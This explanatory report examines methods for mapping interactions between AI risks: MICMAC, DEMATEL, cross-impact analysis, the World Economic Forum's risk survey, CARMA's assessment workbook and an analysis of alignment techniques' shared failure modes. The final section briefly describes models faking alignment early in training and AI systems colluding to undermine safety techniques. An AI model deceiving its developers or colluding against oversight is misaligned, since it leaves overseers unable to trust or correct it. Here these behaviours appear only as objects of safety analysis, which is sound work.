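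To find the two-step influence of competitive dynamics on weapons, take each risk that could stand in between and multiply the grade of the link into it by the grade of the link out of it. Then add the products:

$$0 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 + 1 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 10$$

The 9 is the route through dangerous capabilities, and the last 1 is the route through false information. If the cells held only zeros and ones, the result would be the number of two-step paths. With grades, a path made of two strong links counts nine times as much as a path made of two weak ones. Doing this for every cell gives the squared matrix:

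| Two-step influence | Competitive dynamics | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks | False information | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 4 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 21 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| False information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Competitive dynamics now come first, by a wide margin. The reason is easiest to see from a shortcut. A risk's two-step total is the sum of the original row sums of the risks it influences, each multiplied by the grade of the link:

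$$\text{competitive dynamics: } 3 \times 6 + 1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 21$$
$$\text{dangerous capabilities: } 1 \times 5 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 13$$

Competitive dynamics have one strong link, which leads to the most influential risk in the table. Dangerous capabilities have greater direct influence, but mostly on weapons and false information, which have little influence on other risks. The direct ranking orders risks by their immediate influence on the others, and the two-step ranking orders them by their influence through one intermediate risk.

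The reversal depends heavily on one cell, the link from competitive dynamics to dangerous capabilities, which the group graded 3. With a grade of 2, competitive dynamics would still lead, by 15 to 12. With a grade of 1, dangerous capabilities would lead by 11 to 9. The group should therefore check how sure it is of that grade before relying on the new order.

### Loops on the diagonal

The diagonal of the original matrix is empty by convention, since assessors don't rate how much a risk influences itself. After squaring, the numbers on the diagonal represent loops that leave a risk and return to it through another risk. The 4 for competitive dynamics is the sum of 3 for the loop through dangerous capabilities ($3 \times 1$) and 1 for the loop through weapons ($1 \times 1$). In the first loop, a race produces more dangerous systems, and seeing a rival's dangerous system makes the race more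 intense.

Each two-step loop appears twice on the diagonal, once for each of its members. For example, the loop between competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities also accounts for the 3 in the second row. Without the diagonal, the row sums measure only how much each risk affects the others, and they fall to 17, 10, 4 and 1. The risks keep the same order here, but in other matrices the order could change.

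Readers can't tell from a number on the diagonal whether the loop makes things worse. If seeing a dangerous system frightened developers into slowing down, the loop would restrain the race, but a group that graded only strength would still enter a 1. Readers also can't tell how fast the loop runs, since one turn might take a week or ten years.

### How far to follow the chains

Cubing the matrix counts three-step routes, and higher powers count longer ones. Arcade and colleagues report that the ranking usually stops changing once routes of four or five steps are included, and the MICMAC software stops at the ninth power. In the example, the order stays the same from the second power to the ninth, although at the third power competitive dynamics lead by only 47 to 43.

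Settanni and colleagues point out that the method's inventors assumed, without proving it, that the ranking would settle. The clearest exception is a matrix without loops, such as the example with the cut-off at 2. It has no route longer than two steps, so its third power contains only zeros and can't be used to rank anything. ISM, by contrast, works best without loops, because no item then shares a level with one it affects. Yet 44% of the studies Settanni and colleagues reviewed combined ISM with MICMAC. Most of these skipped the multiplication and used only MICMAC's chart, as Akbar and colleagues did.

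That chart plots each item by its influence (row sum) and its dependence (column sum), and divides the items into four groups:

| | Low dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | Influential: drives the system | Relay: passes on what it receives, often unpredictably |
| Low influence | Autonomous: largely separate | Dependent: mostly a result of the others |

In the example, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities are influential, and weapons and false information are dependent. There are no relay risks, which would be the hardest to manage because the effects of trying to reduce one can feed back to it through a loop. An influential risk isn't necessarily a good target, since Arcade and colleagues note that influential variables often lie outside the control of the people in the system. For example, a single AI company can't do much to end a competitive race.

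In a larger matrix, counting indirect influence can change the rank of many items. In Arcade and colleagues' ranking of 65 variables from a study of an African country, economic management stayed first, but the results of development aid rose from 10th to 3rd, and the quality of economic infrastructure fell from 15th to 31st. In their experience, about 80% of the results confirm what the group already thought, which they take as partial validation. This is weak evidence, because the same group supplied the grades. The surprising 20% is more useful, because the group can trace each surprise to the cells that caused it and decide whether it believes those grades.

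### Adding all the steps together

The two-step table ignores direct links, and the original table ignores everything else. DEMATEL (short for Decision Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory) combines routes of every length and gives less weight to the longer ones. The analyst first divides the whole matrix $X$ by its largest row sum, here 6, to get $A$, and then adds up the powers:

$$T = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

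Each extra step adds another factor of one sixth, which keeps the total finite. The direct link from competitive dynamics to weapons contributes $1/6$, or about 0.17. The route through dangerous capabilities still contributes more, at $3/6 \times 3/6$, or 0.25. Fang and colleagues use the same inverse for project risks, but their cells hold probabilities, and a grade divided by six is not a probability.

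The row sums of $T$ measure total influence, and the column sums measure total dependence. DEMATEL's users add the two to get an item's "prominence" and subtract them to get its "relation", which is positive for a net cause and negative for a net effect. For the example, the rounded results are:

| Risk | Influence | Dependence | Sum (prominence) | Difference (relation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 1.87 | 0.75 | 2.62 | +1.12 |
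| Dangerous capabilities | 1.75 | 0.87 | 2.63 | +0.88 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.69 | 1.62 | 2.31 | −0.93 |
| False information | 0.28 | 1.35 | 1.64 | −1.07 |

Competitive dynamics have the highest influence, but by a much smaller margin than in the squared matrix, because the direct links count again. Dangerous capabilities have the highest prominence, by 0.01. Either could be called the "most important" risk, so a summary needs to specify the column. High prominence can also mislead someone looking for causes. Weapons have a prominence of 2.31, not far below the highest scores, but mostly because other risks feed into them.

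*Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* applies DEMATEL to 15 obstacles to using AI in medicine. Data privacy has the highest prominence (6.82) and is the strongest net cause (+0.94). Algorithmic bias is also a net cause (+0.41), while leadership is a net effect (−0.12). The division between causes and effects is less firm than it looks, since a few different grades could make leadership a net cause.

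### Cells that hold probabilities

Cross-impact analysis requires more of the experts. Gordon asks them, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" The question only works for events that either happen or don't by some date. "Competitive dynamics" is a condition that is always present to some degree, so an assessor would have to replace it with something like "by 2030, a leading developer releases a model without finishing its safety tests". The 3 in the first row of the example might then become a rise in the probability of a dangerous release from 20% to 45%, which, unlike the 3, is a claim about the world that could turn out to be wrong.

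Gordon illustrates the analysis with five events in the chemical industry, including more government intervention in innovation and a falling return on conventional research. The falling return has an initial probability of 20%, which rises to 40% if the government intervenes more. A computer converts these probabilities to odds, 0.25 and 0.67, and stores their ratio, about 2.7. It then picks an event at random, draws a random number to determine whether the event happens, and multiplies the odds of the other events by the relevant ratios, using a separate set if the event doesn't happen. Once every event has been determined, it starts a new round. After many rounds, an event's new probability is the share of rounds in which it happened. Working with odds keeps the probabilities below 100%, however many influences combine.

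To test a policy or a scenario, the analyst changes one probability and runs the program again. When Gordon makes government intervention certain, the probability of falling returns rises from 20% to 29%. This is well short of the 40% in the cell, probably because of the order of the draws. In about half of the rounds, the program draws falling returns before government intervention, so the intervention can't affect the result. This would give a probability of about 30%, the average of 20% and 40%, which is close to the published figure. The other figures in Gordon's two tests fit the same pattern. An analyst who wants the probability of falling returns given government intervention should therefore take it from the cell instead of the simulation, or have the program draw the events in the order in which they could really happen.

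Gordon concedes that nobody has proved that experts judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) nevertheless encourages companies trying to build artificial general intelligence to use cross-impact analysis before especially important decisions, such as releasing a new model. It recommends starting with a group of internal experts. It also acknowledges that the method is complicated and slow, and reports that a search found no empirical studies of its accuracy.

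## Which organisations map interactions between AI risks, and what do they ask?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) maps how 33 global risks, including AI, trigger one another, based on the answers of 934 people. The Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a non-profit project in the United States, offers a spreadsheet in which assessors pair the features of a single AI system and look for dangerous combinations. Neither organisation takes a list of AI risks, such as the 24 MIT subdomains, and asks about every pair.

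### How the World Economic Forum asks about links

The World Economic Forum ran its survey from 12 August to 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, after removing duplicates and any completed in under two minutes. Business people made up 38% of the sample and academics 24%, and most of the others came from civil society, governments and international organisations. The respondents are generalists, unlike the AI specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

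Each respondent saw ten risks, picked at random from the 33. For each one, they could choose up to five risks from the full list that it was likely to trigger. This amounts to filling in ten rows of a matrix with at most five marks per row. The limits keep the work manageable, since 33 risks have 1,056 possible directed links and each respondent marked at most 50.

The price is that fewer people judge each row. If all 934 had answered for all ten of their risks, about 283 people would have judged each one:

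$$934 \times \frac{10}{33} \approx 283$$

The real number is probably lower, because the 934 include anyone who gave at least one link.

The map leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents chose. This presumably means 25% of the people who saw the risk in question, or about 71 of 283. If it meant 25% of all 934 respondents, a link would need 234 votes, or 83% of those who could choose it.

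On the first reading, the cut-off is fairly low. Someone who picked five of the other 32 risks at random would choose any given one 16% of the time, and a link that barely makes it onto the map was chosen by about a quarter of respondents. The margin of error for such a link is about five percentage points either way, so chance may explain why a link at 23% is left off the map and one at 27% is included.

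The limit of five choices most understates the links from risks with many consequences. Suppose AI could trigger 25 of the other risks about equally. If each respondent picked five of the 25, about 20% of respondents would pick each link, and the map would show none of them. A risk with only five obvious consequences would get five strong lines. This could matter particularly for AI, which people use in almost every part of the economy.

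The strength of a line reflects how many people chose the link, not how large the effect is. If nearly everyone thinks one risk slightly worsens another, the line between them will be stronger than the line for a severe effect that only specialists know about.

### What the map shows about AI

The World Economic Forum also publishes a separate map for "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". It includes 13 other risks, which fall roughly into five areas:

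| Area | Risks on the AI map |
|---|---|
| Information and rights | Misinformation and disinformation; online harms; censorship and surveillance; erosion of human rights or civic freedoms |
| Security | Cyber insecurity; crime and illicit economic activity; disruptions to critical infrastructure |
| Economy | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment; inequality; disruptions to an important supply chain |
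| Politics and society | Societal polarization; geoeconomic confrontation |
| Technology | Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies |

In its chapter on AI, the World Economic Forum counts misinformation and cyber insecurity among the risks "most closely associated" with AI, but doesn't specify whether they are causes or effects. It is more specific about frontier technologies, a category that includes quantum computing. Respondents named AI risks as the third most common consequence of these technologies, after cyber insecurity and misinformation. Frontier technologies may therefore be on the AI map mainly as a cause of AI risks, while misinformation is probably there mainly as an effect.

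Geoeconomic confrontation, in which countries use trade, sanctions and investment as weapons, could be included because it affects AI or because AI affects it. The chapter describes rivalry leading major powers to rush AI into military use before testing it properly, because each fears falling behind. But AI also makes some countries richer and stronger than others, which could intensify the rivalry.

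Some of the 13 risks may be linked to AI only through others. The World Economic Forum describes a chain in which AI displaces workers, job losses increase inequality, and inequality drives polarization. Unemployment, inequality and polarization all appear on the AI map. MICMAC includes an instruction to leave out indirect effects, but the survey's published method doesn't mention one, so a respondent who had this chain in mind could reasonably have chosen all three. If respondents did so, the survey's matrix would be unsuitable for MICMAC's multiplication.

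The AI map omits several risks that the chapter links to AI. State-based armed conflict is missing, although the chapter warns that an automated early-warning system could misread a missile test and start a war. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are missing, although the chapter mentions small groups using AI to design bioweapons. An economic downturn is also missing, although the chapter explains how mass unemployment could cause one. The specialists in the Delphi study, by contrast, put "cyberattacks and weapons" near the top of their list.

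Respondents may have seen a link even where the line is missing. Up to a quarter of them could have chosen armed conflict without the line appearing, and many others might have added it if they had been allowed a sixth choice. Blanks in any matrix are ambiguous in the same way, but the World Economic Forum could remove much of the ambiguity here by publishing the percentage for every pair.

### AI as a single item on the list

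The survey has one row for all harms of AI and separate rows for misinformation, cyber insecurity, inequality and other risks that AI can make worse. Respondents had to decide for themselves where a harm like AI-generated propaganda belongs.

The severity rankings suggest that this was a real difficulty. AI ranks 30th out of 33 for the next two years but fifth for the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The World Economic Forum says the two-year rank may be low because respondents think the harms of AI are still distant, or because they see AI "as a segment of other more current risks", such as armed conflict or misinformation.

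If the second explanation is right, the line linking AI and misinformation may be partly a false positive, because the two categories overlap and a deepfake, for example, fits both.

The single row also means that the survey can't show how AI risks affect one another. If a race between developers weakens testing and this leads to the release of a dangerous model, the whole sequence falls within "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". The survey can show some of the consequences, such as a cyberattack, so it is more useful to a government that wants to know where AI might cause trouble than to an AI company deciding which of its own problems to fix first.

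### Why the biggest circle may not be the biggest cause

The main map shows each risk as a circle, sized by what the World Economic Forum calls "a simple tally of all bidirectional relationships". This appears to be the number of votes for the risk as a cause plus the number for it as a consequence. By this measure, inequality is the most interconnected risk for the second year in a row, closely followed by economic downturn.

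Like prominence in DEMATEL, such a total can be high for a risk that is mostly an effect. Here the limit of five choices makes this especially likely. Suppose 280 people see each risk and all of them use their five choices. Every risk then gets exactly 1,400 votes as a cause, whether it has huge consequences or hardly any. The votes it gets as a consequence have no such limit, since a respondent can name the same risk as a consequence of all ten risks on the screen. With invented numbers for two risks, the totals might look like this:

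| | Votes as a cause | Votes as a consequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that mostly drives others | 1,400 | 300 | 1,700 |
| Risk that mostly results from others | 1,400 | 3,000 | 4,400 |

The second circle is more than twice as big as the first, entirely because the second risk received more votes as a consequence. Some people choose fewer than five, so votes as a cause will vary a little, but they can't vary nearly as much as votes as a consequence. A large circle therefore mainly shows that people see the risk as a result of many others.

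In the preface, the World Economic Forum describes inequality as "fuelling other global risks". That may be true, but the tally is weak evidence for it. Inequality would have the same large circle if respondents thought that almost everything made it worse and had no strong views about what it leads to.

In MICMAC and DEMATEL terms, the survey's design makes its row sums nearly equal, so only its column sums are informative. Publishing the two sums separately would help but wouldn't identify the main drivers. To identify them, the survey would need to let respondents choose as many consequences as they liked, or grade each one.

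The survey contains information about the direction of individual links, and the World Economic Forum reports some of it. For example, respondents identified polarization as a contributor to misinformation, inequality and violence within countries. They also named five main consequences of geoeconomic confrontation, including armed conflict and disrupted supply chains. A similar ranked list for AI, with a second list of the risks that most often lead to AI harms, would answer most of the questions the AI map leaves unanswered.

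Even with full data on direction, the answers would cover only propagation. Respondents could not record that one risk makes another less likely, that two risks have a common cause, or that they do more damage together than separately. (Tests of earlier editions against real events are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

### Pairing the features of one AI system

CARMA's method starts from the AI system instead of the world. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of failures is to end in, say, damage to the core of a nuclear reactor. Engineers can break a power plant into parts with known failure rates. AI systems don't come apart so neatly, so the method divides them into "aspects" of four kinds:

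- capabilities, such as planning or the use of software tools
- domain knowledge, such as biology or cybersecurity
- affordances, the conditions that let the system act, such as its access to other computers
- impact domains, the parts of life where harm occurs, such as people's health or a country's institutions

There are ten groups of aspects and about 60 individual ones. Assessors first take them one at a time and imagine how each could lead to harm. They can then examine them in pairs, a step called second-order assessment. For each pair, Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider whether the two aspects could

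- enable a path to harm that neither makes possible alone
- amplify a risk that already exists
- transform a risk into a different kind of risk

For example, a model that knows a lot about computer security but can't reach any other computer can only give advice. A model that has access to a company's network but knows little about security might delete files by accident. A model with both the knowledge and the access could break into systems on its own, which is a new path to harm. If the model only helped a human attacker who would have succeeded anyway to work faster and attack more targets, that would be amplification. The boundary between the categories is vague, so an assessor could often defend more than one answer.

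The result isn't strictly a risk interaction matrix, because most of its rows and columns aren't risks. Knowledge of biology is harmless in itself and often useful. One advantage is that a developer can change an aspect directly, for instance by restricting the model's network access, but can't directly change "competitive dynamics".

But it also mixes different kinds of pairs. Seven of the ten groups describe the system and three describe where harm occurs. If assessors pair every group with every other, they get 45 pairs:

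| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two features of the system | 21 | Reasoning and high-risk knowledge |
| A feature and a place where harm occurs | 21 | Agency and society |
| Two places where harm occurs | 3 | Society and the biosphere |

The method is best at the first kind. An "interaction" of the second kind may mean little more than that a feature of the system can harm someone, which the assessor has probably recorded already. Only the third kind resembles the links in the World Economic Forum's survey, and it is very coarse because it has just three pairs.

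Splitting the ten groups into individual aspects gives about 1,800 pairs. At two minutes per question and three questions per pair, one person would need about 180 hours to assess them all, compared with four and a half hours for the groups.

### From a cell to a risk level

The workbook includes a table called the Aspect Interaction Matrix, and assessors work through its columns as a checklist for generating scenarios. When they find a meaningful interaction, Wisakanto and colleagues have them write a new scenario in a log, explain the mechanism, and estimate how severe and how likely the outcome is. This log is the main record of interactions. A later reader can see what the assessor thought would happen and disagree with a particular step, which interaction scores often don't allow.

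Severity has six levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths. Likelihood has nine levels, most of which cover a factor of ten. (The severity table contains at least one apparent slip. It puts 12 million people out of work at level 4 but only 15,000 at level 5, so an assessor should check the other columns before grading a scenario about jobs.)

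To estimate the likelihood, assessors can break a scenario into steps:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

If these are 50%, 1% and 10%, the chance of harm is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. As in the chain of failing safeguards, each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps.

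A lookup table then turns each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose an assessor finds three scenarios for the model with security knowledge and network access:

| Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its knowledge helps a criminal | 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Its access leads to an accident | 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 | 4 |
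| With both, it shuts down a power grid | 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 5 |

The workbook's report card has separate columns for single aspects and for interactions. A 4 in the first column and a 5 in the second would show that the interaction is worse than either aspect alone, which the World Economic Forum's circles can't show.

Within each column, the report card gives only the highest level for each group of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum so that an average wouldn't dilute the worst scenario. It also avoids adding up scenarios that overlap. But the maximum doesn't show how the risk grows when there are many separate scenarios. If ten independent interactions each had a one-in-500 chance of shutting down a power grid, each would be at level 5, and so would the maximum. The chance that at least one happens is about one in 50, which belongs at level 6. A second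 output lists how many scenarios fall at each combination of severity and likelihood, so a careful reader could notice the ten, but the report card would still show level 5.

When a team does the assessment, each member makes an independent estimate, and the members compare their reasons if the estimates differ widely. If they still disagree, the workbook uses the highest remaining estimate. This is cautious, but it means that a bigger team will tend to produce higher risk levels than a smaller one assessing the same system.

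### What the pairwise step leaves out

None of the three questions about a pair covers a common cause or a correlated failure, but the workbook's list of 26 "propagation operators" does. These are short descriptions of how a harm can spread or grow. One of them, correlation, covers harms that emerge when a system makes similar decisions for a very large number of users. Another, compounding, covers harms that appear only when other problems also occur.

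In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses, and the errors build up over time. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same group of patients gets worse care everywhere. Doctors also come to rely on the systems, which makes the problem harder to undo. A table that pairs the features of one system would probably not show this risk, because it comes from many providers using similar models.

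Whether an assessor looks for such effects depends on which version of the procedure they use. CARMA offers 11 versions, from quick to thorough. Five include the pairwise step, four include the propagation operators, and only two include both. The version that PRA for AI, the project's website, recommends for a balanced, standard assessment includes the pairs but not the operators. An organisation that follows this recommendation will therefore be prompted to ask which features of its model are dangerous together, but not what happens if everyone's models fail in the same way.

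Wisakanto and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They list developing methods to identify correlated failures across several AI systems as one of the most important tasks for future research, since current approaches often cover one system at a time.

There is also little evidence about how well the pairwise step works. The workbook was still an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, and they listed public case studies as future work. Experts from other high-risk industries reviewed the method and liked its structure, but their approval doesn't show that two teams would find the same interactions in the same model. Wisakanto and colleagues expect that the risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible.

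PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* presents both the pairs and the operators as additional analyses, which assessors may carry out depending on their needs. Making them optional is understandable, given the hours involved. But a report card may lack an interaction column because the assessors chose a shorter procedure, so readers should check the version code before concluding that a system has no dangerous combinations.

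### What official rules ask for

Wisakanto and colleagues find that laws and official guidelines do little to require companies to assess interactions between AI risks or to explain how. They distinguish between binding laws, such as the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's consumer protection law for AI, and voluntary texts. The voluntary texts include the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and two international standards for managing AI risks.

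In their account, the laws set requirements and leave organisations to work out how to meet them. The voluntary texts describe useful procedures but offer few concrete methods, and often lack a systematic way to identify hazards or estimate risks. Organisations that follow them often struggle to find new kinds of failure, particularly those that emerge from complex interactions. If this is right, companies choose whether to fill in a table of risk pairs, and two that follow the same guideline may examine interactions quite differently or not at all.

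CARMA has an interest in this conclusion, since it offers a workbook to fill the gap. The assessment is from 2025, and it covers the third draft of the EU code.

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using their method for the Map and Measure parts of the NIST framework and for the analysis of systemic risks in the draft EU code. An interaction matrix would fit there, but that doesn't make it a requirement. A company could analyse cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control thoroughly in three separate chapters without mentioning the other two risks in any of them.

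AI companies' safety policies, at least the early ones, have a similar gap. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Wisakanto and colleagues reviewed examples that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024, and criticised such policies for concentrating on a few threats and overlooking interactions between capabilities or between AI systems. A model could stay below the limit for every capability on the list and still be dangerous because of how two of them combine.

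Researchers have gone further than regulators in naming a method. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* and the 2024 catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* both include cross-impact analysis. A company that used the method would still have to choose the events, the experts and the wording of the questions.

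## Can dependencies be worked out from shared causes of failure?

An assessor can list the conditions under which each item fails, then fill in a table of pairs by counting the conditions that each pair shares, without judging any pair directly. For example, two smoke alarms that run on mains power share one condition, because a power cut disables both.

The assessor starts with a table that has the items in its rows and the causes of failure in its columns. Write $M_{ik} = 1$ if item $i$ can fail because of cause $k$, and 0 if it can't. The number of causes that items $i$ and $j$ share is then

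$$O_{ij} = \sum_k M_{ik} M_{jk}$$

because each product is 1 only if both items have the cause. Doing this for every pair gives a square table. It covers only common causes, and it is symmetric, so it can't show that one failure triggers another.

Assessing 24 risks against ten causes takes 240 judgements, only slightly fewer than the 276 needed to compare every pair of risks. For 60 risks, it takes 600 instead of 1,770. The bigger advantage is that a reader who doubts a number can look up which causes it came from.

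### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai apply this idea to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The items are therefore safeguards instead of risks, and a shared cause is a condition that could defeat two safeguards at once. They chose seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer.
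- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
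- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, a new AI learns from the combined result, and the process repeats.

They call the causes "failure modes", and define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. These are also seven:

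- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs in money or performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in their development to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems work together to undermine the technique.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
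- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: what a model learns from alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

In the table below, X means that the technique has the failure mode, a dash means that it doesn't, and a question mark means that Dung and Mai consider it unclear. (They use a tick for "doesn't have it", which is easy to misread.)

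| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | X | X | – | X | X | X |
| AI feedback | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Weak-to-strong | – | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| Debate | ? | X | – | X | X | X | X |
| Representation engineering | – | – | X | – | – | – | X |
| Scientist AI | X | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
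| Iterated amplification | X | – | – | – | – | – | X |

The marks come from arguments, not experiments. For example, human feedback gets a dash for collusion because people provide the training signal directly, which leaves no second AI to collude with. AI feedback gets an X because the model in training and the model that rates it might cooperate.

### From causes to pairs

Dung and Mai compare the techniques in words and don't count the overlaps, but the counts follow directly from their marks. Counting only the Xs gives this table of pairs, with each technique's own number of failure modes on the diagonal:

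| | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Repr. engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AI feedback | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weak-to-strong | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Debate | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repr. engineering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Scientist AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
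| Amplification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share all six of their failure modes so, judging by this list, a developer who already uses one gains no new protection by adding the other. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, generalisation.

The zeros for Scientist AI are uncertain because they exclude question marks. If every question mark counts as an X, Scientist AI's overlap with debate rises from zero to three (safety tax, capability and collusion).

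The original table also contains information that the pair counts omit. Six techniques have an X for generalisation, so one condition could defeat all six even if a developer used them together. The pair counts show only that any two of the six share a condition, not that all six share the same one.

### What Dung and Mai conclude

Dung and Mai sort the techniques into three groups. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and share almost all their failure modes, because they all rely on the standard way of building a model, in which developers first train it on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it on examples and feedback. Scientist AI and iterated amplification are expensive and mostly avoid those failures. Debate and representation engineering fall between the other two groups in cost and complement each other.

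They conclude that relying only on the three cheap techniques is very risky. They consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these have the fewest failure modes. They doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind will accept the cost, but think publicly funded projects might. They also recommend research on how models generalise from alignment training and on combining debate with representation engineering, which on their analysis "prevents almost all failure modes".

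A low overlap in causes of failure is only useful if a developer can use both techniques. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while the standard methods add most of the alignment afterwards. Scientist AI needs an entirely new training method. So the differences that keep these techniques from failing together also make them harder to combine.

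Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory and uncertain, and present it as a proof of concept. They considered only a sample of techniques and failure modes. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they regard as promising extra layers because these methods work so differently.

### How much depends on single marks

Some of the marks don't match their explanations. The mismatches are in both the October 2025 preprint and the version published in July 2026.

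Dung and Mai's table is inconsistent with their text in places, most importantly on iterated amplification. The table shows it as free of deception and collusion, but they write that AIs working on different subtasks "may be prone" to both. Later they list only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the danger of early deception, which again implies that iterated amplification is vulnerable. The table also has a question mark for Scientist AI's capability, but the explanation ends by calling capability a failure mode.

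Correcting these three marks changes the order of the techniques. The last two columns add up the failure modes that a technique shares with each of the other six:

| Technique | Failure modes, as marked | Failure modes, as explained | Total shared, as marked | Total shared, as explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Iterated amplification | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
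| Debate | 5 | 5 | 16 | 18 |
| Human feedback | 5 | 5 | 17 | 19 |
| AI feedback | 6 | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong | 6 | 6 | 19 | 22 |

Iterated amplification now has four failure modes, only one fewer than human feedback and more than representation engineering, so it is no longer among the techniques with the fewest. Even with the original marks, it only tied with representation engineering, which needs far fewer resources.

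Dung and Mai are also inconsistent about representation engineering. They mark generalisation as one of its failure modes and call it a key one, since training on a model's internal patterns might teach the model to deceive more effectively. But when they compare representation engineering with debate, they write that it is prone to deception and "not to the others", which include generalisation. Applying that remark as well would leave it with one failure mode and a total overlap of 4, the lowest of any technique. The remark is probably a slip, because they later say that all but one of the techniques are prone to generalisation failures.

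"May be prone" could reasonably be marked with a dash, a question mark or an X, but the mark should be the same in every row. For weak-to-strong generalisation, Dung and Mai call collusion a "possible" failure mode and deception a "potential" one, and mark both with an X. They also find it only plausible that AI feedback fails to prevent emergent misalignment, and apply that reasoning to weak-to-strong generalisation. If all of these became question marks, the two techniques would share three definite failure modes instead of six.

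The number of failure modes that two techniques share depends as much on the choice of columns as on the marks. The capability, emergent misalignment and evaluation columns have an X for the same four techniques. An assessor who saw all three as consequences of the standard way of building models might merge them into one column. Human feedback would then share two failure modes with debate, down from four, and two with representation engineering.

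Splitting a column can also lower the overlap between two techniques. "Capability" covers both extreme ability and sudden jumps. Human feedback fails at extreme ability because people can no longer judge the answers, and Dung and Mai consider the speed of progress largely irrelevant to it. Weak-to-strong generalisation is meant to work at any level of ability, but fails if a jump leaves the supervisor too far behind. Both techniques therefore have an X under "Capability", but for different reasons. With separate columns, their overlap falls from five to four.

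The evidence supports the broad division better than the ranking. None of the three corrections affects the large overlap among the three cheap techniques, and representation engineering shares at most two failure modes with any other technique. But the evidence is too weak to rank the three techniques at the top of the last table.

### Why a count isn't a correlation

A count treats all causes as equally likely. Suppose there's a 50% chance that developers refuse to pay a high safety tax, and a 5% chance of each of the other six conditions. Suppose also that the conditions are independent, and that a technique always fails if one of its conditions occurs. Using the original Xs, the chance that AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation both fail is

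$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

Scientist AI and iterated amplification share only one cause of failure, the safety tax, but the chance that both fail is 0.5. That is almost twice the chance for the pair that shares six causes.

An X also doesn't record how likely the technique is to fail once the condition occurs, since the definition requires only a "non-negligible" chance. Suppose two techniques share a condition that has a 20% probability. If each technique fails 10% of the time when the condition occurs, independently of the other, the probability that both fail is 0.2%. If each fails 90% of the time, that probability is about 16%, but the marks would be the same.

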